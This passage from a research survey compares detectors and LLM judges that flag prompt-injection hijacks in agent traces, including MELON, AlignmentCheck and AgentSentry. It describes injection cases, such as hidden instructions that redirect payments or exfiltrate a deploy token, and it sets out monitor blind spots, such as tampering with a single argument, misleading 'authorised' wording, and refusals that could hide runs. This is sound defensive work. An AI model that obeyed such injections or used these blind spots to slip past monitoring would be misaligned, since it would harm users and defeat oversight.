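| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
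| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Benign | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Failed attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The baseline handles full hijacks but misses most attacks that corrupt only one or two steps of an otherwise normal run. It also flags resisted attacks nearly twice as often as benign runs, because the text still contains the suspicious words. Auditors most need to distinguish resisted attacks from successful ones, and DriftNet flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks.

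Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute the improvement to processing the steps in sequence. The comparison can't establish that, because the baseline's input is six numbers while DriftNet's is the full text. The wording alone might explain much of the difference. Abbasi and colleagues found that surface text is almost enough to separate AgentDrift's attacked runs from the others, because of templates left by the generator.

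The invented users often reveal a run's label, so a detector could also use them as a shortcut. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that this shortcut can't explain the localisation results, because the users don't reveal which step was hijacked. That is true, but the injections also arrive at regular positions, and always guessing the third step would find the injection in 91% of the dataset's full hijacks. This makes the exact-match figure less impressive than it looks, although a fixed guess would not reproduce DriftNet's results on all three attack patterns.

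Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet from its description, since its code and weights are not public, and left out the agent's reasoning. Their version reached an F1 of 0.973 on the same split, which gives the headline score some independent support. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the result suggests that DriftNet doesn't need the agent's reasoning, which a hijacked model may have written.

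### What DriftNet got wrong

DriftNet made 26 errors in the test, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain read them all. Of the 12 missed attacks, eight were delayed executions, three were partial hijacks and one was a full hijack. In 11 of them, the hijacked action, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder, involved only people and things the user already knew. The four features about outside recipients and web addresses can't capture such actions.

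Nine of the missed runs also had no readable instruction in the observation labelled as the injection point, only what looked like a routine tool result. The researchers attributed these cases at least partly to mistakes in generating the dataset, and it is hard to see how any detector could find an instruction that isn't there. But the agent's actions might still have looked wrong given the user's request, so bad data may not fully explain the misses.

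The 14 false alarms were eight benign runs and six hard negatives. Most came from web and coding tasks. Ordinary browsing leads to outside web addresses, as data theft can. In coding, legitimate security patches, cleanup commands and log inspections resembled what an intruder might do after breaking in.

DriftNet made almost all its errors with high confidence. It gave 11 of the 12 missed attacks a probability below 0.12, and 12 of the 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99. Moving the threshold would therefore recover few of the missed attacks. For the same reason, analysts shouldn't treat the probability as a measure of how certain the verdict is. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend recalibrating it on separate data before using it to rank alerts.

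AgentDrift's runs have only 3 to 11 steps, while a real agent may take hundreds. DriftNet's four extra features need a list of the user's contacts and known domains, and the researchers didn't measure how well it works without one.

### Simple models on text embeddings

A supervised detector may not need a transformer. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares several kinds of model on the same runs. Abbasi and colleagues call this detector MCPShield, after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

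Zavrak represents each run as a graph with one node per tool call. Some links join consecutive calls. Others join two calls when text from the start of one call's response reappears in the other's arguments, which suggests that data passed between them. Each node holds either metadata (the tool's name, a number derived from the arguments and the length of the response) or embeddings of the arguments and the response. A graph neural network such as GraphSAGE combines information from linked calls before it classifies the run. The other models ignore the links and use the average and maximum values of the embeddings.

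The main test uses RAS-Eval, with 605 benign and 3,797 attacked runs. The test tasks did not appear in training.

| Model | Input | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Text embeddings and links | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Neural network without links | Text embeddings | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | Text embeddings | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
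| Random forest | Text embeddings | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | Text embeddings | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

With metadata alone, GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of only 0.640. The content of the calls mattered far more than which tools the agent used or how the calls were linked. XGBoost, which ignores the links, did better than every graph network. Relations between calls may still be useful for detection, because Zavrak's links rest on crude text matching and record far less than AgentArmor's dependency graph.

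XGBoost's precision works out to about 99%, mostly because attacks make up 86% of the runs. A detector that flagged every run would have a precision of 86%. On ATBench, where the classes are balanced and the attacks subtler, a random forest had the highest AUROC, 0.784. It caught 61.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

RAS-Eval's attacks also differ from most prompt injections because the attacker directly changes a tool's arguments, its response or both, for example by changing "true" to "false" in a safety check. The label marks tampering, whether or not the attacker achieved a goal. In one training run of GraphSAGE, recall was 86.9% when both the arguments and the response had changed, but only 36.8% when just the arguments had. Zavrak explains that replacing a single value, such as a file path, barely changes the embedding. An account number is also a single value, so a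 detector that relies on embeddings alone could easily miss a payment to the wrong account.

The test may have been easier because all the attacked runs come from a single model, glm-4-flash, while the benign runs come from eight. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify glm-4-flash, but the embeddings might still capture its writing style. The benchmark has too few benign glm-4-flash runs to compare attacked and benign runs fairly for that model alone.

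Most operators have many benign runs but few labelled attacks, so Zavrak tried training a graph network on benign runs before refining it with labels. On the RAS-Eval benchmark, this extra training did not make up for a shortage of labelled attacks. With a tenth of the labels, the AUROC was 0.686 with the extra training and 0.800 without it. With all the labels, the two were almost equal, at 0.939 and 0.944.

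## Language models that judge the trace

A language model can also judge a run without any training on the agent's earlier runs. The auditor gives it the user's request and some or all of the trace, and asks whether the agent did something the user didn't want. The model can handle unfamiliar tools because it can interpret their names and arguments much as a person would. Its accuracy depends heavily on which parts of the trace it is given and how the question is worded.

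### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck is an open-source judge from Meta. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, present it as an experimental part of a security toolkit that Meta uses in production. It checks the agent's actions one at a time, and for each action the judge model sees:

- the user's request;
- the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, cut to a fixed length;
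- the latest action, with the reasoning behind it, the tool's name and the arguments.

The designers don't show the judge what the tools returned, because an injection in an email could hijack the judge as well as the agent. The agent may still repeat the injected text in its own reasoning, so some risk remains.

The judge is prompted to decide whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. An action counts as misaligned if it is clearly unrelated to the request and has some effect. Loosely related actions and actions that change nothing, such as waiting, are acceptable. "When in doubt", the judge should assume that the action is fine. In the prompt's examples, if the user wants a summary of news about renewable energy, a news search is acceptable but opening the user's private notes is not. The judge describes the agent's reasoning, explains its own, and ends with true (misaligned)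 or false.

In one AgentDojo run, a user asks for feedback on the websites of two people, Dora and Eve. The judge answers false when the agent opens Dora's site, and true when the agent then opens a site the user never mentioned. One true answer is enough to flag the whole run. To get a graded score instead, Abbasi and colleagues take the highest probability that the judge gives to "true" at any step.

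If a judge flags a run whenever it flags any one action, false alarms are more likely in long runs. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, independently of each other, it would flag 9.6% of harmless runs with 10 actions and 63% of those with 100. Errors within a real run are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

Leaving out observations also limits what the judge can check. In the banking example with the planted "March difference" email, the judge would see three plausible calls and an account number. It could not check whose account it was, because the payment history is an observation, so it would have to rely on the agent's reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues point out that agents often state their motive openly, for example that they are transferring money because a website told them to. If the agent wrote less, or the log omitted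 its reasoning, the judge would have very little evidence.

Meta tested AlignmentCheck on its own set of 300 benign and 300 malicious scenarios. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge model, it caught over 83% of hijacks and flagged 2.5% of benign runs. The smallest Llama models raised many more false alarms. They can also flag a hijack correctly but explain it wrongly. In one published run, an injection makes a shopping agent list saved apartments. All six Llama models flag the run, but the smallest model's explanation describes a product search instead.

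The researchers also applied the judge to recorded AgentDojo runs by ten agent models and counted every flagged run as stopped. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 2.9%, and the share of benign tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. So AlignmentCheck caught about 84% of the successful attacks and flagged about 10% of the successful benign runs. That false-alarm rate is about four times the 2.5% on Meta's own scenarios.

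### Telling the judge what the agent is for

AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, while Copty and colleagues at Microsoft compare them with the agent's purpose. A language model first condenses the organisation's policies, the agent's role and its configuration into a structured profile. The profile lists what the agent is for, which workflows and tools it may use, and where the arguments of its calls may come from. The operator needs to create the profile only once per agent, unless the configuration or policies change.

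The researchers tested this on 10,536 AgentDojo runs in which GPT-4o was the agent. The attack succeeded in 2,480 runs and failed in 7,959, and the other 97 were benign. GPT-4o was also the model behind every judge, and each judge gave a score from 0 to 1. AlignmentCheck normally answers only true or false, so they modified it to give a score. They also describe all four judges as receiving the tool outputs, which the released AlignmentCheck leaves out.

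The table gives precision, recall and F1 at a threshold of 0.5. The false-positive rates follow from precision, recall and the number of runs.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 0.909 |
| Trace only | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 11.5% | 0.843 |
| Trace and the agent's configuration | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% | 13.0% | 0.897 |
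| Trace and the structured profile | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 9.1% | 0.949 |

Information about the agent clearly helps. Giving the trace-only judge the agent's raw configuration raises AUROC by 5.4 points, and turning that configuration into a profile adds another 5.2. But AlignmentCheck, which has no information about the agent, raises far fewer false alarms than any of the other three judges. The same model judges the same runs in every row, so the wording of the question must matter a great deal.

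The profile judge has the best AUROC but much lower precision than AlignmentCheck because precision depends on the 0.5 threshold and AUROC doesn't. Copty and colleagues note that the judges' scores are not on a common scale, so 0.5 can be a strict threshold for one judge and a lenient one for another. The profile judge gives about 735 uncompromised runs a score of 0.5 or more, compared with about 97 for AlignmentCheck. It mostly gives compromised runs even higher scores, so it still ranks runs well. AlignmentCheck's instruction to pass doubtful actions probably keeps its scores for uncompromised runs low.

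AlignmentCheck loses AUROC on the attacks it misses. It flags 91.2% of compromised runs and leaves 98.8% of clean runs unflagged. Every flagged compromised run scores higher than every unflagged clean run, and these pairs alone contribute 0.912 × 0.988 = 0.90 to its AUROC. Its actual AUROC is only 0.909, so the attacks it misses must score below nearly all the clean runs. Lowering the threshold would catch few of them until it flagged almost every run. The same calculation for the profile judge gives 0.85, well below its actual AUROC of 0.949, so its scores contain much more information beyond the verdict at the 0.5 threshold.

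AlignmentCheck is therefore the better choice for an operator who has to use a threshold of 0.5. The profile may be better for someone who can set the threshold using labelled runs or wants to rank runs for review. Copty and colleagues report that the profile catches more attacks than the other judges at most false-positive rates, especially low ones. This suggests that a higher threshold would remove many of its false alarms.

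The comparison provides almost no evidence about performance on ordinary work, because only 97 of the 8,056 uncompromised runs were benign. A judge that flagged every benign run and no unsuccessful attacks would have the same 1.2% false-positive rate as AlignmentCheck. AgentDojo also treats every user request as legitimate, which suits a judge that compares actions with the request. So AgentDojo can't test whether the profile catches agents doing what a user asked for but the operator forbids.

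Abbasi and colleagues found a similar AUROC, 0.930, for AlignmentCheck with an open model on their own AgentDojo sample. But its precision would be under 10% if 2% of runs were compromised.

### Judges that see only the final reply

Some evaluators give the judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. This takes little compute, but the judge can't detect a hijack that the reply conceals, even though its measured recall may look fairly high.

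*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how this happens, using a simulated customer-support desk that handles refunds. A script produces correct runs, and a program then changes one step and replays the rest, so each faulty run has a "clean parent", the correct run it came from. The test has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent may refund the wrong amount while the reply still states the right one.

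Mohammadi measures detection by the difference between two flag rates:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

The same model, Qwen2.5 14B, acted as a judge of the reply alone and as a judge that checks every step.

| Fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired discrimination |
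|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order instead of the refund policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skips the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops too early | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

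In the first four rows, the reply-only judge receives identical text for the faulty run and its clean parent. It gave both runs the same verdict in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare. It therefore flags the clean parents of the wrong-refund runs as often as the runs themselves, so its 76% recall on wrong refunds does not measure detection.

Recall varies between these four faults because the judge flags some kinds of honest reply more often than others. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in three of the scenarios where the agent rightly refers the case to a person. Faults that can occur only in refund cases therefore appear easier to detect. Mohammadi reran the judge with the same prompts and runs on a newer version of the software that serves the model, and recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%. The judge still did not distinguish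 faulty runs from clean ones.

The step judge flagged every fault in the first four rows and none of the 100 clean runs, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%. But it rarely checked the reply against the evidence. One reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though no cancellation appeared in the run. The judge marked all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The program used four different invented promises. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 runs that contained it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs.

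A judge that sees every step can still miss faults if the prompt tells it to look for the wrong thing. Mohammadi also gave the model the full trace but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. With this prompt, paired discrimination on the four faults that don't affect the reply fell from +1.00 to +0.69. The judge still caught every refund that had the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check, but it caught only 6 of the 50 unnecessary order lookups.

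A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its 99% recall would look excellent in a test without clean runs, but the paired measure shows that it could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

These faults are breaches of procedure, not hijacks, and both judge models date from 2024. The step judge, despite its perfect scores here, also did worse on less artificial runs. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases itself, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them. The step judge flagged only 6 of those 13, along with 4 of the other 47. The reasons for comparing each faulty run with a clean version don't depend on these scores, however, and apply equally to tests of hijack detectors.

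### A judge that inspects the machine

Sometimes even the full trace lacks the evidence a judge needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a presentation to an internal group that includes an outside address. The trace shows a routine internal email, and the leak can be found only by looking up the group's members. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) uses this example to explain why its judge inspects the computer after the run.

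Their state judge can search but not change the files, settings and other data the agent left behind, and it isn't given the trace. It selects which signs of harm to look for, then checks for them. The researchers compared it with a trace judge and with a single judge that had both kinds of evidence, using the same model and list of harms for all three.

Two of their three test sets come from DecodingTrust. In one, the agent has shell access to a file system, and in the other it has a web browser. Most cases in these two sets are variations on a known harm, such as a stolen file saved under a different name. The third set, OS-Harm, has 150 runs of agents operating a desktop computer, and people have labelled each run as safe or unsafe.

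| Harmful runs caught | File system (44 runs) | Browser (22 runs) | OS-Harm (61 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace judge | 68% | 23% | 67% |
| State judge | 89% | 95% | 64% |
| Either of the two | 93% | 95% | 77% |
| One judge with both kinds of evidence | 91% | 91% | 69% |

The trace and state judges miss different runs. Of the 127 harmful runs, both judges caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, and only the trace judge caught 10. Flagging a run when either judge reports harm raises recall from 60% with the trace judge alone to 86%. It also raises the number of false alarms from 6 (7%) to 15 (17%) on the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs that both judges ruled on.

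A single judge given both kinds of evidence investigates less than the state judge. On the OS-Harm runs, the combined judge made an average of 12.6 tool calls and the state judge 24.1, although both had the same budget. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge given an account of what happened largely stops investigating for itself. They recommend keeping the verdicts from the two kinds of evidence separate and examining a run more closely when they disagree. Their evidence for the drop in investigation is strong, but the combined judge's recall is lower by only one or two runs in each DecodingTrust set.

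For injected instructions, the trace seems more important than these totals suggest. In the part of OS-Harm's prompt injection category that all the judges ran on, six runs were harmful. With GPT-4.1 as the judge model, the state judge caught one of the six, a trace judge caught five, and the combined judge caught all six. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because an agent can obey an injection without leaving a lasting change on the machine. The state judge also had trouble with deletions. In one run, it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, but the trace contained the delete command.

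Setia and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a task can mislead a judge. They had agents carry out the same harmful command with the same result, and changed only the text around it. The trace judge detected 4 of 6 runs when the task asked for a compliance report, but 1 of 6 when the task also said the action was authorised. Six runs per version are too few to establish the effect (p = 0.24). The state judge detected all six in both versions, as expected, because it was not given the text.

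This kind of judge needs access to the machine as the agent left it, or to a copy. That is feasible in a benchmark, but an auditor who has only the logs can't use it. It is also fairly expensive, at about $0.51 per OS-Harm run with GPT-4.1 and $0.04 with a DeepSeek model. Setia and colleagues suggest running it once over a set of tasks to find kinds of harm that the existing checks miss, then writing cheap fixed checks for them, rather than using the judge for continuous monitoring.

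### Choosing which actions to judge

AlignmentCheck calls a model for every action, which becomes expensive when an agent takes many actions. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of model calls by putting a gate, a set of rules that take little compute, in front of the judge. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command that fits a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. The judge examines an action only if a rule selects it.

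The judge then reads the task, the agent's most recent records and a description of the rules that fired. It gets the agent's own commands, messages and reasoning in full, but ordinary tool output is shortened. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run.

A language model writes the rules. It starts with a single rule that selects every action able to change something or send information out, together with a generic prompt for the judge. In each round, it sees examples of missed attacks and false alarms and proposes new rules and a new prompt. The system accepts the proposal only if it increases

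J = TPR − FPR − λ × C / C₀

Here TPR is recall, FPR is the false-positive rate, C is the average number of tokens the judge uses per run, and C₀ is the same average for the starting configuration. The weight λ is 0.1, so cutting token use by half of C₀ raises J as much as a gain of five percentage points in recall. On the 80 runs used for tuning, five rounds raised recall from 47.5% to 95.0% and the false-positive rate from 5.0% to 7.5%, while tokens fell from 34,300 to 15,700 per run. J therefore rose from 0.325 to 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7 / 34.3 = 0.829.

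J gives recall and the false-positive rate equal weight, which is questionable for an audit of mostly clean runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs were compromised, raising recall by one percentage point would catch one more compromised run, while raising the false-positive rate by one point would add 99 false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the system on 149 OpenAgentSafety runs, 81 unsafe and 68 safe, from tasks it had not seen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge.

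| Configuration | Recall | False-positive rate | Actions judged per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Compared with judging every action, the tuned gate uses 69% fewer tokens and halves the false-positive rate, but it misses more unsafe runs. It catches nearly twice as many unsafe runs as the untuned gate while judging about a third as many actions. Its improvement over the untuned gate therefore comes from better selection of which actions to judge, a better prompt, or both.

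Judging every action caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the decisive action. The skipped actions were the two browser clicks logged without their labels, a software upgrade, a Python call missing from the gate's keyword list, and a final report that no rule covered. In the other five, the gate sent the relevant actions to the judge, but the judge's verdicts were too mild to flag the run.

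The 5.9% false-positive rate may be too optimistic. On a separate validation set, the tuned gate had 78.0% recall but a 24.2% false-positive rate, double the 12.1% before tuning, even though most of the validation tasks also appeared in the tuning data, with runs by other agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high rate to benign runs that repeatedly drew "suspicious" verdicts. The rule that three such verdicts flag a run caused five of the eight false alarms and added only two correct detections. On the test set, the same rule added eight correct detections and one false alarm. Both samples are small (8 false alarms among 33 safe runs, and 4 among 68), so the combined rate of about 12% is probably a better guide than either figure alone.

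The researchers also ran the system on two simulated teams of agents, with ten attacks and ten benign runs each. It caught every attack, raised no false alarms and saved more than 80% of the tokens. However, the benign runs contained no legitimate sensitive operations, so this was an easy test for false alarms.

### When the judge gives no verdict

A judge model may refuse to read a trace that contains harmful material. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the model provider's safety filter rejected 15 of the tuned system's 347 requests. In one case, the agent's task was to take screenshots "silently" every few seconds. A neutral review prompt didn't prevent the refusal, but removing the word "silently" did.

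Zhang and colleagues count a refusal as a flag. Fourteen of the refusals were in unsafe runs and one was in a safe run, so the policy worked well here. But 14 of the tuned system's 59 correct detections therefore came from the provider's filter, not from the judge's assessment. If refusals did not count as flags, recall would be between 55.6% and 72.8%. The exact figure is unknown because the audit of a run stopped at the first refusal, and the judge might have flagged the run after seeing later actions.

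Treating the judge model's refusals as clean would be dangerous, since an attacker could then hide a compromised run by including text that the model won't process. Counting refusals as flags is safer, but an auditor should report them separately, because another model might refuse less often and the system's recall could then drop for no apparent reason.

Judges also fail to return a usable verdict for more mundane reasons, such as answering in the wrong format. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) measured how often this happens in a comparison of five judges on 5,219 recorded runs from R-Judge, ATBench, TraceSafe and MCPHunt (a benchmark about data passing between services). Four are ordinary language models that explain their verdicts. The fifth, JEV, is a commercial model that answers a fixed set of questions with a choice and a probability but no explanation.

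| Judge | Usable verdicts | Precision | Recall | Median time | Cost per 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 95.5% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1 second | $2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.4% | 91.9% | 64.1% | 33 seconds | $149 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.9% | 51.6% | 75.6% | 8 seconds | $13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 93.3% | 49.4% | 36 seconds | $84 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.4% | 92.0% | 37.2% | 29 seconds | $49 |

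Precision and recall are averages over the four benchmarks and cover only the runs with a usable verdict. Leaving out the other runs can be very misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a usable verdict on only 151 of the 500 ATBench runs. It was right on 98.7% of those, which is 29.8% of the full set.

Wang and Gao suggest using JEV to screen every run and a slower model to review the ones it flags. JEV is cheap enough to use on every run, and the approach needs no hand-written or learned gate. But the second model can't catch the unsafe runs that JEV misses, which are about a fifth of all unsafe runs on average and nearly a third on MCPHunt.

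All the judges in this comparison read a whole run at once, and the two best did much worse on long runs. JEV's F1 fell from 85.2% on runs of 5 to 8 steps to 57.5% on runs of more than 16 steps, and GLM-5.2's fell from 78.5% to 50.6%. Length may not be the cause, because most of the long runs come from MCPHunt, which was the hardest of the four benchmarks for both judges.

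## Testing whether the injected text caused the outcome

A judge assesses whether an action fits the user's request, while a causal test checks, more narrowly, whether the agent would have taken the harmful action without the injected text. For example, if the agent would have sent money anyway, the injected text did not compromise the run.

This counterfactual definition correctly classifies some cases that a check of the final state misclassifies. In AgentDojo's denial-of-service attacks, for example, running the same task without the injection would show whether the attack caused the failure or the agent would have failed anyway.

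The definition needs care about what to remove, however. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email. Deleting the email would stop the payment, because the account number is in it, yet the payment is legitimate. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, therefore separate the facts in an observation from its power to direct the agent. Their ideal measure for a tool call *c* is

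control effect = log p(*c* | original observations) − log p(*c* | observations that inform but don't direct)

If the agent makes a call with probability 0.9 normally and 0.009 in the restricted version, the control effect is log 100, or about 4.6. If the second probability is 0.8, the effect is only about 0.12. In practice, detectors approximate this measure because nobody knows how to remove the directing part of the text perfectly, and providers of commercial models often don't disclose the probabilities.

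Removing one email at a time can also miss duplicate injections. If two emails carry the same instruction, the transfer still happens when either one is removed, so each looks harmless. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which studies accidents among groups of agents and robots, looks for a minimal set of events whose removal would have prevented the outcome. It grades the responsibility of each event in the set as 1 divided by the total number of events that must be removed or held fixed. Here, both emails would be removed and nothing held fixed, so each email gets a grade of 1/2.

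### Removing the injection from a graph

An auditor who has only the log can't observe what the agent would have done without the injected text, and has to model it. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents a system for this called CausalTrace. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The page contains a hidden instruction to create a deploy token (an access credential) and send it to an attacker's web address. The agent opens the settings, creates the token, builds a web request and sends it, and each of these steps could be legitimate by itself.

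CausalTrace converts the trace into a structural causal model, in which each event depends on the events that directly caused it. Events can be linked by data dependency, trust transfer or state enablement. In the GitLab run, a data link would record that the token reappeared in the web request, a trust link that the agent acted on text from the issue page, and an enablement link that opening the tokens page made it possible to create a token. CausalTrace then sets the injection to "absent" and computes which later events could still occur. If the token no longer reaches the attacker, the injection was necessary for the theft.

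This answer depends on several assumptions about the graph:

- The log must contain every important route of influence. If a framework silently inserted a poisoned memory, there is no event to remove.
- The links must be real. A false link from an injection to a legitimate payment would make an unsuccessful attack look successful.
- The system must know which sources to trust and what the user authorised. Mothukuri and Parizi characterise an attack as a path from untrusted content to a sensitive action that the user never requested. Paying a new supplier's emailed bill creates a similar path, but at the user's request.

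*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* tests its system on crowdsourced traces, agent benchmarks, and semi-real and real scenarios. The abstract reports strong detection, better than content-based detectors, and high recall for the links in an attack chain, but it gives no precision, recall or false-positive rate for detection. The system combines the counterfactual step with a classifier and watermark analysis, so a good overall score wouldn't by itself show that the counterfactual step works.

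### Hiding the user's request

Rerunning the agent shows the counterfactual outcome directly, so it doesn't have to be modelled. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual counterfactual by removing the user's request and keeping the observations. A hijacked agent is following the injection, so it should make the same tool call without the request, while a legitimate call should disappear.

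MELON works as follows:

1. When the agent proposes a call, MELON gives the same model everything the tools have returned so far. A neutral task replaces the user's request, asking the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
2. MELON stores the calls that the model proposes in this masked run. The masked run has no user task to finish first, so it may reach the attacker's call several steps early.
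3. MELON compares embeddings of the original call and the stored calls, and raises an alarm if any pair has a similarity above 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the text.

In the banking example, the masked run should send the "March difference" to the attacker, as the compromised run did. If the original agent ignores the injected instruction and pays the supplier, the recipients differ and MELON should raise no alarm. Zhu and colleagues considered flagging every run whose masked version makes any call, but rejected this because it would also flag unsuccessful attacks. The comparison can still fail because two transfers to different people can have similar embeddings.

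On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%, a reduction of about 98.5%. It also flagged 9 of 97 benign tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues regard these alarms as legitimate security warnings, but for an auditor looking for compromised runs, they are false alarms unless someone has tampered with those instructions.

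Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker wanted to influence the agent's reply, for example by making it recommend an expensive purchase. MELON compares tool calls, so it can't detect this kind of attack. In another ten, the original run reused information it already had while the masked run looked it up again, so the tool calls didn't match.

The "provable" guarantee in the paper's title covers only an extended version of the defence, which averages the results of *n* different masking prompts. If benign runs have a mean similarity of μ and the threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²). With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 prompts, this bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. The bound requires the prompts' errors to be independent, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same text each time. Doing 100 masked runs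 per step would also take a great deal of computation.

### Keeping the request and weakening the instructions

AttriGuard keeps the user's request unchanged and rewrites the observations. A language model first turns structured text into ordinary prose. It then rewrites instructions as descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending the report. The agent's model chooses its next tool call again using the rewritten observations. If it no longer proposes the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still serves the user's task.

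Each replay keeps the original run's earlier actions, because otherwise the two runs could gradually diverge for reasons unrelated to an attack, and a legitimate call might have no match in the replay. The rewriting also has to be strong enough to stop attacks. With GPT-4.1 mini, 12.17% of attacks of one kind still succeeded when AttriGuard only turned structures into prose, and none did when it also rewrote the instructions.

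AgentSentry, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, changes both the request and the observations. After each tool result, it reruns the agent's next decision with the user's request either present or replaced by a probe, which looks for text that tries to direct the agent. The observation is either intact or without the passages that the probe identified. The most direct of the resulting scores is

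S = p(call | request, original observation) − p(call | request, cleaned observation)

Here *p* is the share of reruns that produce the call. The published tests use one rerun per condition, so *p* is always 0 or 1.

In one run, a user asks the agent to schedule lunch. A calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the sent message. The agent first proposes looking up a contact and creating the lunch event. It still proposes both when AgentSentry removes the instruction, so S is 0, although the injection is already in the agent's context. The agent then proposes reading the unread email. It doesn't propose this call when the instruction is removed, so S is 1 and AgentSentry raises an alarm. AgentSentry also removes the instruction from the agent's context, and the agent creates the lunch event.

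AgentSentry also has a rule for gradual attacks that tracks changes over three tool results. With the published settings, this rule can fire when an injection first appears at the third result or later, even if the agent's proposed call doesn't depend on the injection. An auditor using the rule would get alarms for some unsuccessful attacks. The published false-positive rates cover only benign runs, so they don't measure how often this happens.

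### Results on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases and 97 benign tasks. One of them, CausalArmor, removes each piece of untrusted text to estimate how much it influences the agent. *Causal Armor* (Kim, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful injection as a "grounding collapse", in which the user's request no longer decisively supports the action. The table also includes AgentArmor, the dependency-graph detector, which doesn't rerun the agent. The ranges cover GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max.

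| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Benign runs in which it intervened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% to 38.9% | 0% |
| MELON | 1.0% to 1.9% | 14.4% to 23.7% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5% to 7.3% | 20.6% to 25.8% |
| CausalArmor | 12.0% to 13.0% | 45.4% to 66.0% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2.1% to 5.2% |
| AgentArmor | 0.5% to 2.9% | 9.3% to 11.3% |

AgentSentry did best, but its own developers ran the comparison. The competing systems did worse than in their developers' tests. With GPT-4o, MELON intervened in 23 of 97 benign tasks, compared with 9 in its original evaluation. He et al. had reported no successful attacks against AttriGuard on AgentDojo, though they used other agent models and excluded cases in which the user delegates a decision to untrusted content. AgentArmor, which analyses the trace, raised fewer false alarms than MELON or AttriGuard, which rerun the agent, so rerunning doesn't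 guarantee better accuracy.

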